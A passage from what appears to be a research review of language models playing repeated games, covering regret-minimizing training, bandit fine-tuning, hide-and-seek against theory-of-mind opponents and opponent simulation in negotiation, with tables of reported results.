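When every player uses the same kind of network, average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium if the networks are trained to minimize external regret, and a correlated equilibrium if they are trained to minimize swap regret. The second is stricter because it requires that no player can gain by changing its action, even after learning which action was drawn for it.

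Park and Ozdaglar tested both kinds of network in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the equilibrium probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The table shows how much a player could still gain per round after 20 rounds, so lower is better.

| Players | Gain from one fixed action | Gain from replacing one action with another |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities throughout | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| One layer, external regret | 0.083 | – |
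| Two layers, external regret | 0.047 | – |
| Four layers, external regret | 0.065 | – |
| One head per action, swap regret | – | 0.063 |
| Blum–Mansour algorithm | – | 0.062 |

The swap-regret network nearly matched the algorithm it was supposed to rediscover, but only after an adjustment. Each head received full-sized losses in training but losses scaled down by a probability in play. Park and Ozdaglar therefore multiplied the learned step size by three, the number of actions. Without this change, the gain in the last column was 0.097, not much better than playing each action with equal probability.

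Rock-paper-scissors is also a poor game for showing why swap regret matters, because it is zero-sum and low external regret already limits how much an opponent can gain. A better test would be a game in which an optimizer can earn more than its Stackelberg value against Hedge.

### Fine-tuning a language model on its own best games

Regret-loss requires a network that outputs its probabilities directly, so that the effect of each weight on regret is easy to calculate. A language model samples its answer one token at a time, and there is no simple way to calculate that effect through a series of random choices.

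In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a model on its own best attempts at a task, so they need no expert algorithm for it to copy. The model plays the same simulated task several times, and the researchers compute the regret of each attempt and keep the few with the lowest regret. They fine-tune the model to reproduce those attempts, including the reasoning it wrote, then repeat the process with the updated model. The method is called Iterative Regret-Minimization Fine-Tuning. The trainer has to know the payoffs to compute regret, but the model doesn't need them when it later faces a new task.

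Because the method needs only examples of text, it also works on closed models whose developers sell fine-tuning. The researchers used it on three small open models (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-2-9b and Qwen3-8B) and on GPT-4o mini. Newer models have since overtaken all four. The tasks were full-information choices and bandits, and GPT-4o mini also faced bandits with drifting payoffs. The researchers framed GPT-4o mini's tasks as decisions in areas such as healthcare and marketing.

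Park and colleagues report lower regret and a better balance between exploring and exploiting. They also report that the gains carried over to games with different lengths, numbers of actions, payoff patterns and stories. None of the three kinds of task is a repeated game against another player.

Researchers tested the procedure against the adversary that had defeated GPT-4, using a model with a single attention layer that handles only numbers. The model trained on random payoffs in 25-round games with three actions, then played 100 rounds against the adversary.

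| Player | Regret per round |
|---|---|
| Trained layer | 0.43 |
| Follow-the-regularized-leader, step size for 25 rounds | 0.33 |
| Follow-the-regularized-leader, step size for 100 rounds | 0.17 |
| Layer before training | 3.33 |
| Follow-the-leader | 6.67 |

These figures are fitted slopes, which the paper presents as exponents. But 6.67 can't be an exponent, because regret with bounded payoffs can't grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds. It does match the regret per round that follow-the-leader should have here. Follow-the-leader loses 10 points every round, while any fixed action loses 3.33 on average because the three actions share the penalties equally.

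On that reading, training removed most of the regret, and the trained layer came close to a rule tuned for the 25-round games it was trained on. The rule tuned for 100 rounds had about half the regret of the one tuned for 25. Park and colleagues describe the trained layer's regret as sublinear, but because its weights are fixed, it has the same problem with longer games as Park and Ozdaglar's network.

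The filter may have a weakness in bandits, where luck matters a lot. In the earlier example of a hasty player and one who alternates for 60 rounds before settling, the hasty player has lower regret whenever its first pick is lucky. A filter that keeps the games with the lowest regret would then keep the hasty player's game and discard the careful player's, and fine-tuning on lucky games could teach a model to commit too early.

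In a 100-round bandit, the numeric layer's regret grew by about 0.65 per round after training, down from 1.19 before. That was still faster than the greedy rule (0.59) and UCB (0.44), though the trained layer had fewer suffix failures than greedy by the end.

### Lower regret with more suffix failures

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, examined what bandit training teaches a language model. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights on 50-round games with five actions, then tested them on games of up to 300 rounds. Before each choice, the prompt listed how often the model had tried each action and its average payoff. They compared four kinds of training:

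- Reinforcement learning on the payoffs the model received.
- Reinforcement learning on how good the chosen action was on average, which removes the luck in individual payoffs.
- Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 whenever the model picked the same action as UCB, and 0 otherwise.
- Supervised fine-tuning on examples that work through the UCB calculation and then give its choice.

The table shows the larger model's results over 64 test games with the same type of payoffs as in training. Suffix failures are counted from round 150 on.

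| Player | Average payoff over 300 rounds | Rounds with the best action | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Trained on payoffs | 1.01 | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Trained on average quality of choice | 1.01 | 81.1% | 6.2% |
| Trained to match UCB's choices | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| Fine-tuned on UCB calculations | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
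| Greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |

Every kind of training raised the average payoff to about the level of UCB, but also produced some suffix failures, where the untrained model had none. The counts are small, with the worst case, 9.4%, being six games out of 64. A gap of six to none in that direction would arise by chance only about once in 70 comparisons, but the gap between six and UCB's three could easily be luck. Chen and colleagues also found that, after training, the models tended to choose the best action either almost always or very rarely within a game, as a greedy player does.

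A 50-round training game gives a model little reason to explore properly. In the same tests, greedy and UCB both averaged 0.91 per round over the first 50 rounds, and UCB did better only after that. A model rewarded for its average payoff over 50 rounds would therefore gain nothing by switching from greedy play to UCB.

Copying UCB's choices didn't solve the problem, because UCB itself is mostly greedy. Over 300 rounds, it picked the action with the highest average payoff 95% of the time. UCB adds a bonus of C√(log t / n) to the average payoff of an action tried n times by round t, where C is a constant. The model trained to match UCB learned to replace log t with log(n + 1), and it wrote out this version of the formula in 98% of its explanations.

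If C = 0.5 and the player has tried an action five times, UCB's bonus for that action is 0.48 in round 100 and 0.68 in round 10,000, so UCB eventually tries a neglected action again. The model's bonus stays at 0.30 however long the game lasts. The model therefore earns more in a short game, but it can get stuck on a worse action if a better one gives low rewards early on.

What the models learned transferred fairly well between payoffs drawn from a bell curve and payoffs of 0 or 1, and to games six times longer than those in training. The exception was the model fine-tuned on UCB calculations with payoffs of 0 and 1. It had never seen negative payoffs, made systematic arithmetic mistakes on them, and then often ignored its own calculations. The smaller model improved when trained to copy UCB, but not when trained on the average quality of its choices.

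*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) also studies reinforcement learning on decision tasks. The training rewards total payoff, and Park and colleagues point out that it isn't clear this would help when an adversary sets the payoffs. One reason for doubt is that a model can earn high payoffs in training by making choices that an opponent could easily predict.

### Copying an optimal player

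Supervised fine-tuning can also start from solved problems. In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026) train an open model on problems where each action changes the situation that follows, as when a doctor adjusts a patient's treatment over several visits. They compute the best policy for each training problem, generate examples of it in use, and fine-tune the model to continue these examples.

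The optimality gap is how much less a model earns than the best policy would. In long problems where the model could see the full situation, fine-tuning roughly halved this gap compared with an unmodified model given the same examples in its prompt. The gains were also large when the model saw only part of the situation, and when several explanations of how the world works were plausible.

The method avoids what makes bandits hard, which is having to discover good actions by trying them. At test time, the prompt contains examples of the best policy for the problem the model is about to face. In a repeated game against an unfamiliar opponent, no one could supply such examples without already knowing how the opponent would react.

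Their theory has a similar limit. It bounds the gap by the sum of two errors, one that shrinks with more examples in the prompt and one that shrinks with longer training. But it assumes that the model's estimates stay about as accurate in the situations its own choices lead to as in the ones it learned from, and an opponent would have a strong incentive to steer it into unfamiliar situations. The version with several plausible models can plan for the worst of them, which is closer to facing an adversary, but the list of models is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on what the player does.

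### How the methods compare against an adversary

| Method | What the trainer must supply | What it trained | Test against an adversary not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-loss | Random loss sequences | Numeric networks of up to four layers | About as good as follow-the-regularized-leader |
| Swap-regret loss | Random losses and a special network | One numeric layer | None; it played other trained networks |
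| Filtering by regret | Simulated tasks with known payoffs | One numeric layer and four language models | Numeric layer close to a tuned rule |
| Reinforcement learning on bandits | Payoffs, or UCB to copy | Qwen 2.5 models | None |
| Fine-tuning on optimal play | The best policy for every task | A pretrained language model | None |

The positive results in the last column come from small networks that take in a list of numbers and return probabilities. These networks don't have to do arithmetic in words, and training has pushed them toward a rule with a known guarantee. A language model trained on bandits has neither advantage. Its regret could fall on every task in the table and still be high against an opponent who works out its habits. Xie and colleagues' fine-tuning on hide-and-seek is closer to that situation because the payoffs come from another player.

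Even the adversary that the small networks withstood is limited, because it penalises the current favourite each round and never gives up anything now to gain more later. The optimizer that beat Hedge in the game with Left, Middle and Right planned ahead, and a network that training has turned into Hedge should do no better against it than Hedge did.

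## Do language models outplay simpler learners?

Most of the tests so far took their payoffs from a schedule or a simple formula. When the payoffs come from another player that learns, a model also has to avoid being predicted. Xie and colleagues had language models play hide-and-seek against programs whose rules and internal estimates they knew exactly. Several models easily beat a program that follows a simple habit. Against programs that estimate how the player behaves, most untrained models lost, and training brought one of them only to about break-even.

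### The opponents

Hide-and-seek is matching pennies, with the seeker as the matcher. A match lasts 50 rounds, and each score below is an average over 20 matches. The prompt gives the model the rules, its role and the full record of play, but not the kind of opponent it faces.

| Opponent | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Biased random | Picks one action more often than the other, at fixed odds |
| Win-stay/lose-shift | Repeats its last action after a win and switches after a loss |
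| Q-learning | Keeps a running value for each action and favours the higher one |
| ToM0 | Estimates how often the model picks each action and replies to that |
| ToM1 | Treats the model as a ToM0 player, predicts what such a player would do and replies to that |
| ToM2 | Treats the model as a ToM0 or ToM1 player, updates the odds of each and replies to the combined forecast |

ToM stands for theory of mind, the psychologists' term for working out what someone else believes or intends. ToM0 is close to fictitious play. The higher levels track more, with ToM0 storing 2 numbers, ToM1 13 and ToM2 37. All three choose with some randomness, so even a player who knew their rules couldn't be sure of winning every round.

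To play well against them, a model would use the record to forecast the opponent's next move, then play the best reply for its role. If the opponent has a 70% chance of going left, the seeker should go left and the hider right, and either earns 0.4 points on average. Xie and colleagues can score the forecasts directly because they know the exact probability behind each program's move.

The best reply depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls. Forecasts of 51% and 99% lead to the same choice, so good play is only weak evidence of good forecasting.

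### A loss means that the model is predictable

A player who chooses by fair coin flip every round earns 0 on average against any opponent. Over 20 matches, luck would move that average by about 3 points in either direction. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, averaged −13.5 as seeker and −14.4 as hider against ToM2. It won about 36% of rounds, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips, so ToM2 was predicting its choices.

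In matching pennies, one of the two fixed actions always totals at least 0, so a player's external regret is at least as large as its loss. For untrained Qwen2.5-7B playing ToM2, that regret is at least 0.27 per round. Hedge, tuned for 50 rounds, has an expected regret of at most about 8.3 in this game, so its expected loss to any opponent is at most about 0.17 per round, considerably less than the model lost to ToM2.

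Xie and colleagues don't identify the habits that ToM2 detected. Models in the bandit tests often kept repeating one action, which would be enough of a pattern for ToM2 to detect.

### Beating win-stay/lose-shift takes no forecast

In this game, a player who alternates between the two actions beats a win-stay/lose-shift opponent in every round after the first, as long as the opponent never departs from its rule. Suppose the opponent is the hider. If both players go left, the hider loses and switches to the right, where a seeker who also switches finds it. If the hider goes left and the seeker right, the hider wins and stays left, where a seeker who switches finds it. The same reasoning works with the roles reversed.

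That strategy scores 48 or 50 points in a match, depending on the first round. In one set of 20 matches, the untrained Qwen2.5-72B scored 48 every time. A near-perfect score is therefore possible without estimating anything about the opponent, though the model's score doesn't prove that it alternated.

Win-stay/lose-shift was also by far the easiest opponent for a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Xie and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. They trained it on 9,600 stored decisions from matches against all six programs. About half of the available reward was for correctly predicting the opponent's next move, and about half was for then replying correctly to it. The table shows the trained model's average points per match.

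| Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay/lose-shift | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| Biased random | +8.5 | +8.9 |
| Q-learning | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| ToM0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| ToM1 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| ToM2 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

All six scores against the ToM programs are within the range that coin-flipping would produce, as are the scores against ToM3, ToM4 and ToM5, which the training didn't include. GPT-5.4, a much larger model from OpenAI, won clearly in both roles. Xie and colleagues give no scores for the model just before reinforcement learning, so the table doesn't show how much of the trained model's skill came from that step.

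Getting better at beating win-stay/lose-shift could make a model easier for others to predict, since the winning strategy is itself a simple pattern. Between the 100th and 600th training updates, the model's score as hider rose from +25.1 to +33.4 against win-stay/lose-shift but fell from −7.3 to −17.5 against GPT-5.4. But as seeker it improved against both opponents over the same period, so the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

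### Fine-tuning brought the model to break-even

Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on recorded matches against the six programs, labelling each decision with the action that would have beaten the opponent's actual move. After this training, the model scored +2.3 against ToM2 as seeker, up from −13.5, and −1.2 as hider, up from −14.4. Against GPT-5.4, it scored +1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider.

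The improvement against ToM2 is large, but both new scores are what choosing by coin flip would earn. The model may have stopped being predictable without learning to predict ToM2. The labels could have encouraged this. ToM opponents randomize, so the action that would have won a given round is often not the one with the better odds, and a model trained on such noisy examples tends to spread its choices more evenly.

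The model also forecast its opponent less accurately than a simple rule would have. Xie and colleagues measured the forecasts by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the forecast and the opponent's true probability. A forecast of 80% when the truth is 60% has an error of 0.04. They tested a second fine-tuned version, which had learned to write out its prediction before acting, on six recorded ten-round matches. Its error fell from 0.168 before training to 0.131 after, but always answering 50% would have given an error of 0.052.

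On a larger set of recorded matches against ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2, always answering 50% had an error of about 0.059. A player who knew the true probabilities could therefore have earned up to about 0.48 points per round, or 24 over 50 rounds if live matches are similar. The trained models earned almost none of that.

Rewarding accurate probabilities didn't solve the problem either. After 120 updates of reinforcement learning with this reward, the model's stated best reply followed from its stated forecast over 99% of the time. But the forecasts were worse than always answering 50%, with an error of 0.117 against 0.078, and the model lost about 4.4 points per match.

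Fine-tuning directly on the opponent's true probabilities worked much better, cutting the error from 0.081 to 0.010, as long as the prompt named the opponent's type and settings. When Xie and colleagues removed that information on a fresh set of matches, the error rose from 0.012 to 0.052. Further training with the information missing from half the examples brought the error down to 0.034, compared with 0.049 after the same amount of training with the information always present. Forecasts improved for ToM1 and ToM2 but got worse for ToM0. Xie and colleagues tested these forecasts only on recorded matches, where the model's choices can't affect what the opponent does next.

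### Can a stronger model infer what its opponent expects?

GPT-5.4 did better as hider against ToM2 when it had to write out the opponent's likely strategy, the opponent's next move and the best reply before giving its own action. This structured format added 9.0 points per match as hider compared with answering with the action alone, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 14.1. The gain as seeker was 1.7 points, which could be chance. Xie and colleagues ran these matches with GPT-5.4's reasoning switched off, so the format may have helped by letting the model reason before it acted.

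The same format badly hurt some weaker models. Compared with its plain answers, Qwen2.5-32B lost 26.8 points as seeker and 31.9 as hider against win-stay/lose-shift, although the comparisons for the open models also involve differences in prompts and software. One reason may be that small models choose the wrong reply to their own forecast. In a separate check, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, playing as seeker, named the correct reply to its forecast in only 394 of 1,000 rounds, compared with about 500 expected from random choice. It usually avoided the move it had just predicted, which is the correct reply for a hider. As hider, it was right in 959 of 1,000 rounds.

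GPT-5.4 didn't make this mistake in a pilot on 54 decisions from recorded matches. Its chosen action always fitted its own forecast, but it had difficulty making the forecast.

To test this, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's belief, meaning the probability that the opponent assigned to the player's next move. A hider that expects the seeker to go left will usually go right, so a seeker who knows this should go right too. GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions (66.7%) when the prompt contained its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and in 52 (96.3%) when the prompt contained the true belief. Its forecasting error fell from 0.043 to 0.015.

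The true belief also reduced GPT-5.4's expected loss, relative to the best reply, by 0.19 points per round. That would be about 9 points over a 50-round match, but Xie and colleagues didn't test it in live play. GPT-5.4 did clearly worse with beliefs taken from other matches, so it was using the content of the hint and not just benefiting from having one. But the hint is generous, because a player who has it can choose well by following the simple rule in the hide-and-seek example, without understanding how the opponent formed its belief.

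GPT-5.4 could do the arithmetic. When the prompt contained the opponent's exact rules, it calculated the opponent's next probability to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases, using its own running record of the opponent's internal state. Without the rules, its estimates of the opponent's belief were worse than a constant answer of 50%, with an error of 0.027 compared with 0.013.

The record of play contained more information than GPT-5.4 used. A separate predictor had a forecasting error of 0.019 on the same matches, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4. However, the predictor had been trained on these opponents, while GPT-5.4 had to identify an unfamiliar opponent from at most nine earlier rounds. Asking GPT-5.4 to report the opponent's beliefs as well as its next move didn't reliably improve its forecasts.

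### Humans and models against the same bots

Language models do much better when the opponent follows a clear pattern and the game is long. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used existing data on 411 people playing rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots for 300 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B played the same bots, 20 games each.

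Seven of the bots follow a fixed rule, such as playing whatever beats their own last move, in 90% of rounds. The other eight count patterns in the player's moves and always play whatever beats the move they predict. A player who tracks a bot's habits can exploit any of the 15.

The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against the fixed bots, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. People eventually reached a similar win rate. No model or person did much better than chance against the most complex fixed bot, and people and GPT OSS 120B also did little better than chance against the next two most complex. GPT OSS 120B won less often as the games went on, perhaps because it couldn't make good use of a long record of play.

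People and models all won less often against the adaptive bots. The two hardest bots beat people and GPT OSS 120B, whose win rates fell below the one third expected from random play. Gemini and GPT 5.1 did only slightly better than random against those two bots. So even strong models gained little against opponents that tracked their moves in enough detail.

To find out how the players differed, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Programs scored well if they were short and accurately predicted a player's next move. The search produced one program for each kind of player, each with two parts. One part learns the value of each move from past payoffs. The other predicts the opponent's next move from the opponent's past moves and favours the move that beats it.

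The forecasting parts differ in how much they record:

| Player | What the fitted program counts about the opponent |
|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | How often it has played each move |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | How often each move followed its previous move |
| GPT 5.1 | How often each move followed its previous two moves |

A bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays each move a third of the time, so counting its moves doesn't help predict the next one. Tracking which move follows which reveals the cycle within a few rounds. The program for people can still come to beat this bot through its other part, which learns a separate value for each move after each combination of moves in the previous round. That takes more experience, which would fit the finding that people caught up late.

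The programs also differ in how they learn from payoffs. The one for people updates only the move the player chose, as under bandit feedback, while the ones for the language models also update the moves the player didn't choose, as under full information.

None of the programs accounts for an opponent that is also modelling the player, which could explain why the adaptive bots were hard to exploit. But the programs only describe the players' choices, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the models work this way internally. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the model's actual moves a typical probability of about 0.49, compared with 0.33 for guessing, so much of the play remains unexplained.

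Earlier models played much worse. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 10-round games in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random play and GPT-4 did worse than people.

### Knowing the opponent's habits without acting on them

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested whether Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B fail to act on good forecasts. In the simplest games, each player chooses A or B, the payoff table is random, and the opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer. The model must answer with a single letter.

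The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the opponent's strategy from the numbers a model computes internally just before it answers. The probe's estimates were more accurate than the ones the models gave when asked directly.

The models made poor use of this information. Llama earned only 34% of the possible improvement over random play, and the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned 96% of the rest. For all three models, this reply did better than the model's own play in about 95% of games, but that figure counts even tiny gains, such as those over a model that gives the right action 99% probability.

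Some of this failure has nothing to do with the opponent. When payoffs are independent random numbers, in half of all games one action is better than the other whatever the opponent does. The example prompt that Sobotka and colleagues publish contains one such game. B earns 5.4 points more than A if the opponent plays A and 3.5 more if the opponent plays B, so a player only has to read the table to see that B is the right choice.

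However, the models strongly preferred the letter A. They often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the best reply to the probe's estimate, but when B was the best reply, its probability was much lower and varied widely. Swapping the labels showed that they preferred the letter itself, not the option listed first. This kind of bias lowers a model's score against every opponent, and an observant opponent can exploit it.

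The models' estimates also became less responsive over time. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in the estimate with the change prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. In the two-action games, the correlation between the two had fallen by more than half by round 10, and the later changes were smaller than Bayes' rule prescribed. This matters little if the opponent's strategy never changes, but if the opponent learns, the model could end up responding to how it used to play.

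Putting the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices a lot but didn't consistently raise their payoffs, whereas GPT-5.4 benefited greatly from the true beliefs that Xie and colleagues supplied. The results may differ because the models differ. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5.4, mostly acted in line with its stated estimates in two-action games, but less so in games with three actions.

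### When reasoning leads to the wrong opponent

A model that reasons before it answers has more opportunity to turn the record into a good choice, but also more opportunity to abandon one. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, followed this process in a 14-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek. The model played 50 games of a 30-round prisoner's dilemma against each of five fixed strategies. One of them, grim trigger, cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever.

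The researchers cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence and asked it which strategy the opponent was using and what it would play itself. The table compares its answers before any reasoning with its answers at the end of the reasoning. The last two columns give the average probability of the best action.

| Opponent | Identified, before | Identified, after | Best action, before | Best action, after |
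|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning helped the model choose better actions against four of the opponents but halved its chance of choosing the best action against tit-for-tat. The high score against grim trigger is partly misleading, because once the model has defected, the opponent defects forever, and defecting becomes the best reply in every later round. The model therefore scores well for responding correctly to retaliation that it caused. External regret likewise takes the opponent's moves as given.

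In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended up with the wrong strategy against tit-for-tat, it had identified the right one earlier in its reasoning. The average probability of defecting rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten.

The design of the experiment contributed to this, because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks exactly like an opponent that always defects, so the model's own defections had removed the evidence that it should cooperate. If it had cooperated once, it would have lost one point, and a tit-for-tat opponent would have cooperated in the next round. A bandit player who gives up on a good action too early also stops seeing evidence in its favor.

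### Do size and reasoning effort help?

Larger models did not consistently do better against ToM2. With 3 billion weights, Qwen2.5 scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider. With 72 billion, it scored −13.0 and −16.1. The small model may have lost less because it played more erratically, which in this game protects a player who can't predict its opponent.

Whether a model reasons at all seems to matter more than how much it reasons. As hider against ToM2, Google's Gemma 4 won 31% of rounds without reasoning and lost about 19 points per match. With reasoning, it won 48% and lost 1.8 points per match. Xie and colleagues ran the two versions with different software, which may account for some of the gap, but the gap is too large to be chance. Gemma with reasoning also earned 43.9 points as hider against win-stay/lose-shift.

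More effort brought no consistent gain beyond that. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, has low, medium and high reasoning settings. These are its scores as hider:

| Opponent | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay/lose-shift | +28.6 | +33.9 | +30.4 |
| ToM1 | −6.0 | −4.3 | −0.6 |
| ToM2 | −1.6 | −3.0 | −2.3 |

Only the scores against ToM1 improved at each step, and they improved to about 0.

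Models that reason can therefore beat opponents with a regular pattern, and the strongest do so faster than people. Against opponents that model them, reasoning mostly stops the losses. Better forecasts might earn about 20 points per match against the ToM programs, but Xie and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning in its own live matches, so their results don't show whether a strong reasoning model could win those points.

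## Does adding a model of the opponent help?

In hide-and-seek, untrained models lost points by forecasting badly or by choosing the wrong reply to their own forecasts. Several methods try to fix this by adding steps before the model acts, without changing its weights. They help most when the best action depends on the opponent's next move and the model isn't already taking that into account. The gains are often modest compared with the extra computation, and none of the methods has the model plan for how its moves will change what the opponent does in later games.

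### Predicting first, then choosing

The simplest method is to ask the model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, tried this with GPT-4 in ten-round games where the model answered with a single token and so could not write out any reasoning.

Adding a model of the opponent helped in the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which two players choose football or ballet and earn nothing unless they choose the same one. One player prefers football and gets 10 points when both choose it and 7 when both choose ballet. The other player's payoffs are the reverse. People often settle this game by taking turns, so one test partner alternated between the options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its favourite every time, so it matched its partner in only half the rounds.

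GPT-4 could recognize the pattern. When asked to predict the partner's next move, it got the alternation right from round 5 onward. When asked to predict first and then choose, it also began alternating in round 5. With these payoffs, that raises its total from 50 to 71, compared with 85 for a player who alternates from the start.

External regret does not capture this improvement. Against an alternating partner, the best fixed action is to choose the favourite every round, which earns 50. GPT-4's stubborn play therefore had no external regret, although it earned 35 points less than it could have.

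Prediction matters less in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the best reply to any single move. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds when told that its partner would defect once and then cooperate. It returned to cooperation, in round 3, only when told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. Kang's predict-then-act players never reached the cooperative equilibrium.

In the journal version of the study, Akata and colleagues (2025) had 195 people play both games against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. People who faced the version that predicted first scored higher in the Battle of the Sexes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two players cooperated slightly more often, but people's scores didn't differ detectably.

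GPT-4 didn't change its play in the last round, or when the chance of another round changed. A player weighing the future would normally react to both. Newer models that reason before they answer may predict the opponent's play unprompted, although requiring a prediction still helped GPT-5.4 as hider when its reasoning mode was off.

### Simulating the rest of a negotiation

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, studied repeated negotiation, where the model has to choose among countless possible messages. They used two games:

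- In the buyer-seller game, the seller's cost is 43 and the buyer's budget is 63, and neither knows the other's figure. A deal at a price of 50 gives the seller 7 points and the buyer 13. No deal gives both nothing.
- In the resource exchange game, each player holds 25 units of a good worth 0.5 to it and 5 units of a good worth 2.5. The other player's holdings and values are the reverse, so swapping all 25 units of the less valuable goods would earn each player 50 points.

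Each negotiation lasts up to ten turns, and the same two players negotiate repeatedly. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly failed to improve over 20 negotiations, even though the prompt asked them to reflect on earlier ones and do better.

The method adapts smooth fictitious play, a noisy version of fictitious play that matches follow-the-perturbed-leader and so can have low regret. Smooth fictitious play needs a count of how often the opponent took each action, but in a negotiation the same sentence rarely appears twice. It also needs the best reply out of all possible messages, and there are too many to search.

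Liu and colleagues replace both steps with language-model calls. On each turn, the agent does the following:

1. It lists five different strategies, such as splitting the gains evenly, and drafts a message for each.
2. For each draft, it simulates the rest of the negotiation. A second model plays the opponent, after reading the record of past negotiations and summarizing how the opponent behaves.
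3. It sends the draft that led to the highest simulated reward.

The prompt tells the opponent model to assume the best outcome for the agent whenever the model is uncertain. This encourages exploration, much like the bonus in UCB, because an overly optimistic forecast leads the agent to try an action and see its actual result.

The no-regret guarantee doesn't carry over to this version, because the agent adds no noise of its own and picks the best of five drafts, not of all possible messages. The researchers do prove a bound on the loss from an inaccurate opponent model. They state that an agent that plays perfectly against the model loses at most the sum of the model's errors over the opponent's turns, on a scale where the largest reward is 1. Their argument supports only a bound twice as large, because the model can overrate the reply the agent picks while also underrating the best one.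 With five opponent turns and an error of 0.05 at each, the loss could be as high as 0.5.

### What the simulation gained and cost

The table shows average gains over the plain model in the buyer-seller game against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The figures are probably percentages of the 20-point surplus, but the paper doesn't state the unit. The margins of error are about 1 to 3.

| Agent | Another model picks the draft | One long answer imagines everything | Opponent simulation, similar drafts | Opponent simulation, varied drafts |
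|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +0.7 | 0.0 | −1.2 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | +2.1 | +1.4 | +2.8 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3, buyer | +4.1 | +2.6 | +1.6 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | +18.1 | +11.1 | +11.6 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | −1.8 | +0.3 | −1.8 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | +10.6 | +5.3 | −1.3 | +14.7 |

The full method had the highest average in all six rows, and in five of the six settings of the exchange game. Some of the leads, such as 18.5 against 18.1, are too small to mean anything. Surprisingly, the method in the fourth column, which uses the same opponent model but draws its five drafts without first listing strategies, usually did no better than having another model judge the drafts. Simulating the opponent helps little if all the drafts would lead to the same reply.

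Switching on a model's own reasoning mode was an unreliable substitute. It gained Qwen3 11.2 as seller but cost it 0.4 as buyer.

Writing four drafts took about 11 times as many tokens as the plain model for Gemini, 13 times for Claude and 5.5 times for Llama. Writing ten took 13 to 29 times as many across the four models. Gemini and Qwen showed no clear gain from the extra six drafts, while Llama's average gain rose from 8.8 to 14.6. The simulations can run in parallel, so the delay grows much less than the token use.

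The opponents in these tests were learners in that they saw every earlier negotiation. The method also did well against opponents with added self-improvement steps, such as a critic that suggests changes after each negotiation, and against a seller using the same method. But plain Gemini opponents may not have learned much, because two copies of Gemini improved little over 20 negotiations. Success against these plain opponents is better evidence that the agent can learn a stable opponent's habits than that it can adapt to a changing one.

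### Keeping several guesses about the opponent

An opponent model based on average behaviour reacts slowly when the opponent changes strategy. *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model* (Liu, Zhang and Wen, 2026) proposes the Reflective Hypothetical Mind, in which the language model maintains several hypotheses, such as "the opponent counters my last move", and scores each by how well it predicts the opponent's moves.

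Each hypothesis has a value V. After every round, the program updates it by

V ← V + 0.3·(r − V)

where r is +1 if the hypothesis predicted the opponent's move and −1 if it didn't. The agent trusts a hypothesis once V reaches 0.7. Starting from 0, that takes four correct predictions in a row. A single mistake then lowers V from 0.76 to 0.23, and even a hypothesis with a perfect value of 1 falls to 0.4.

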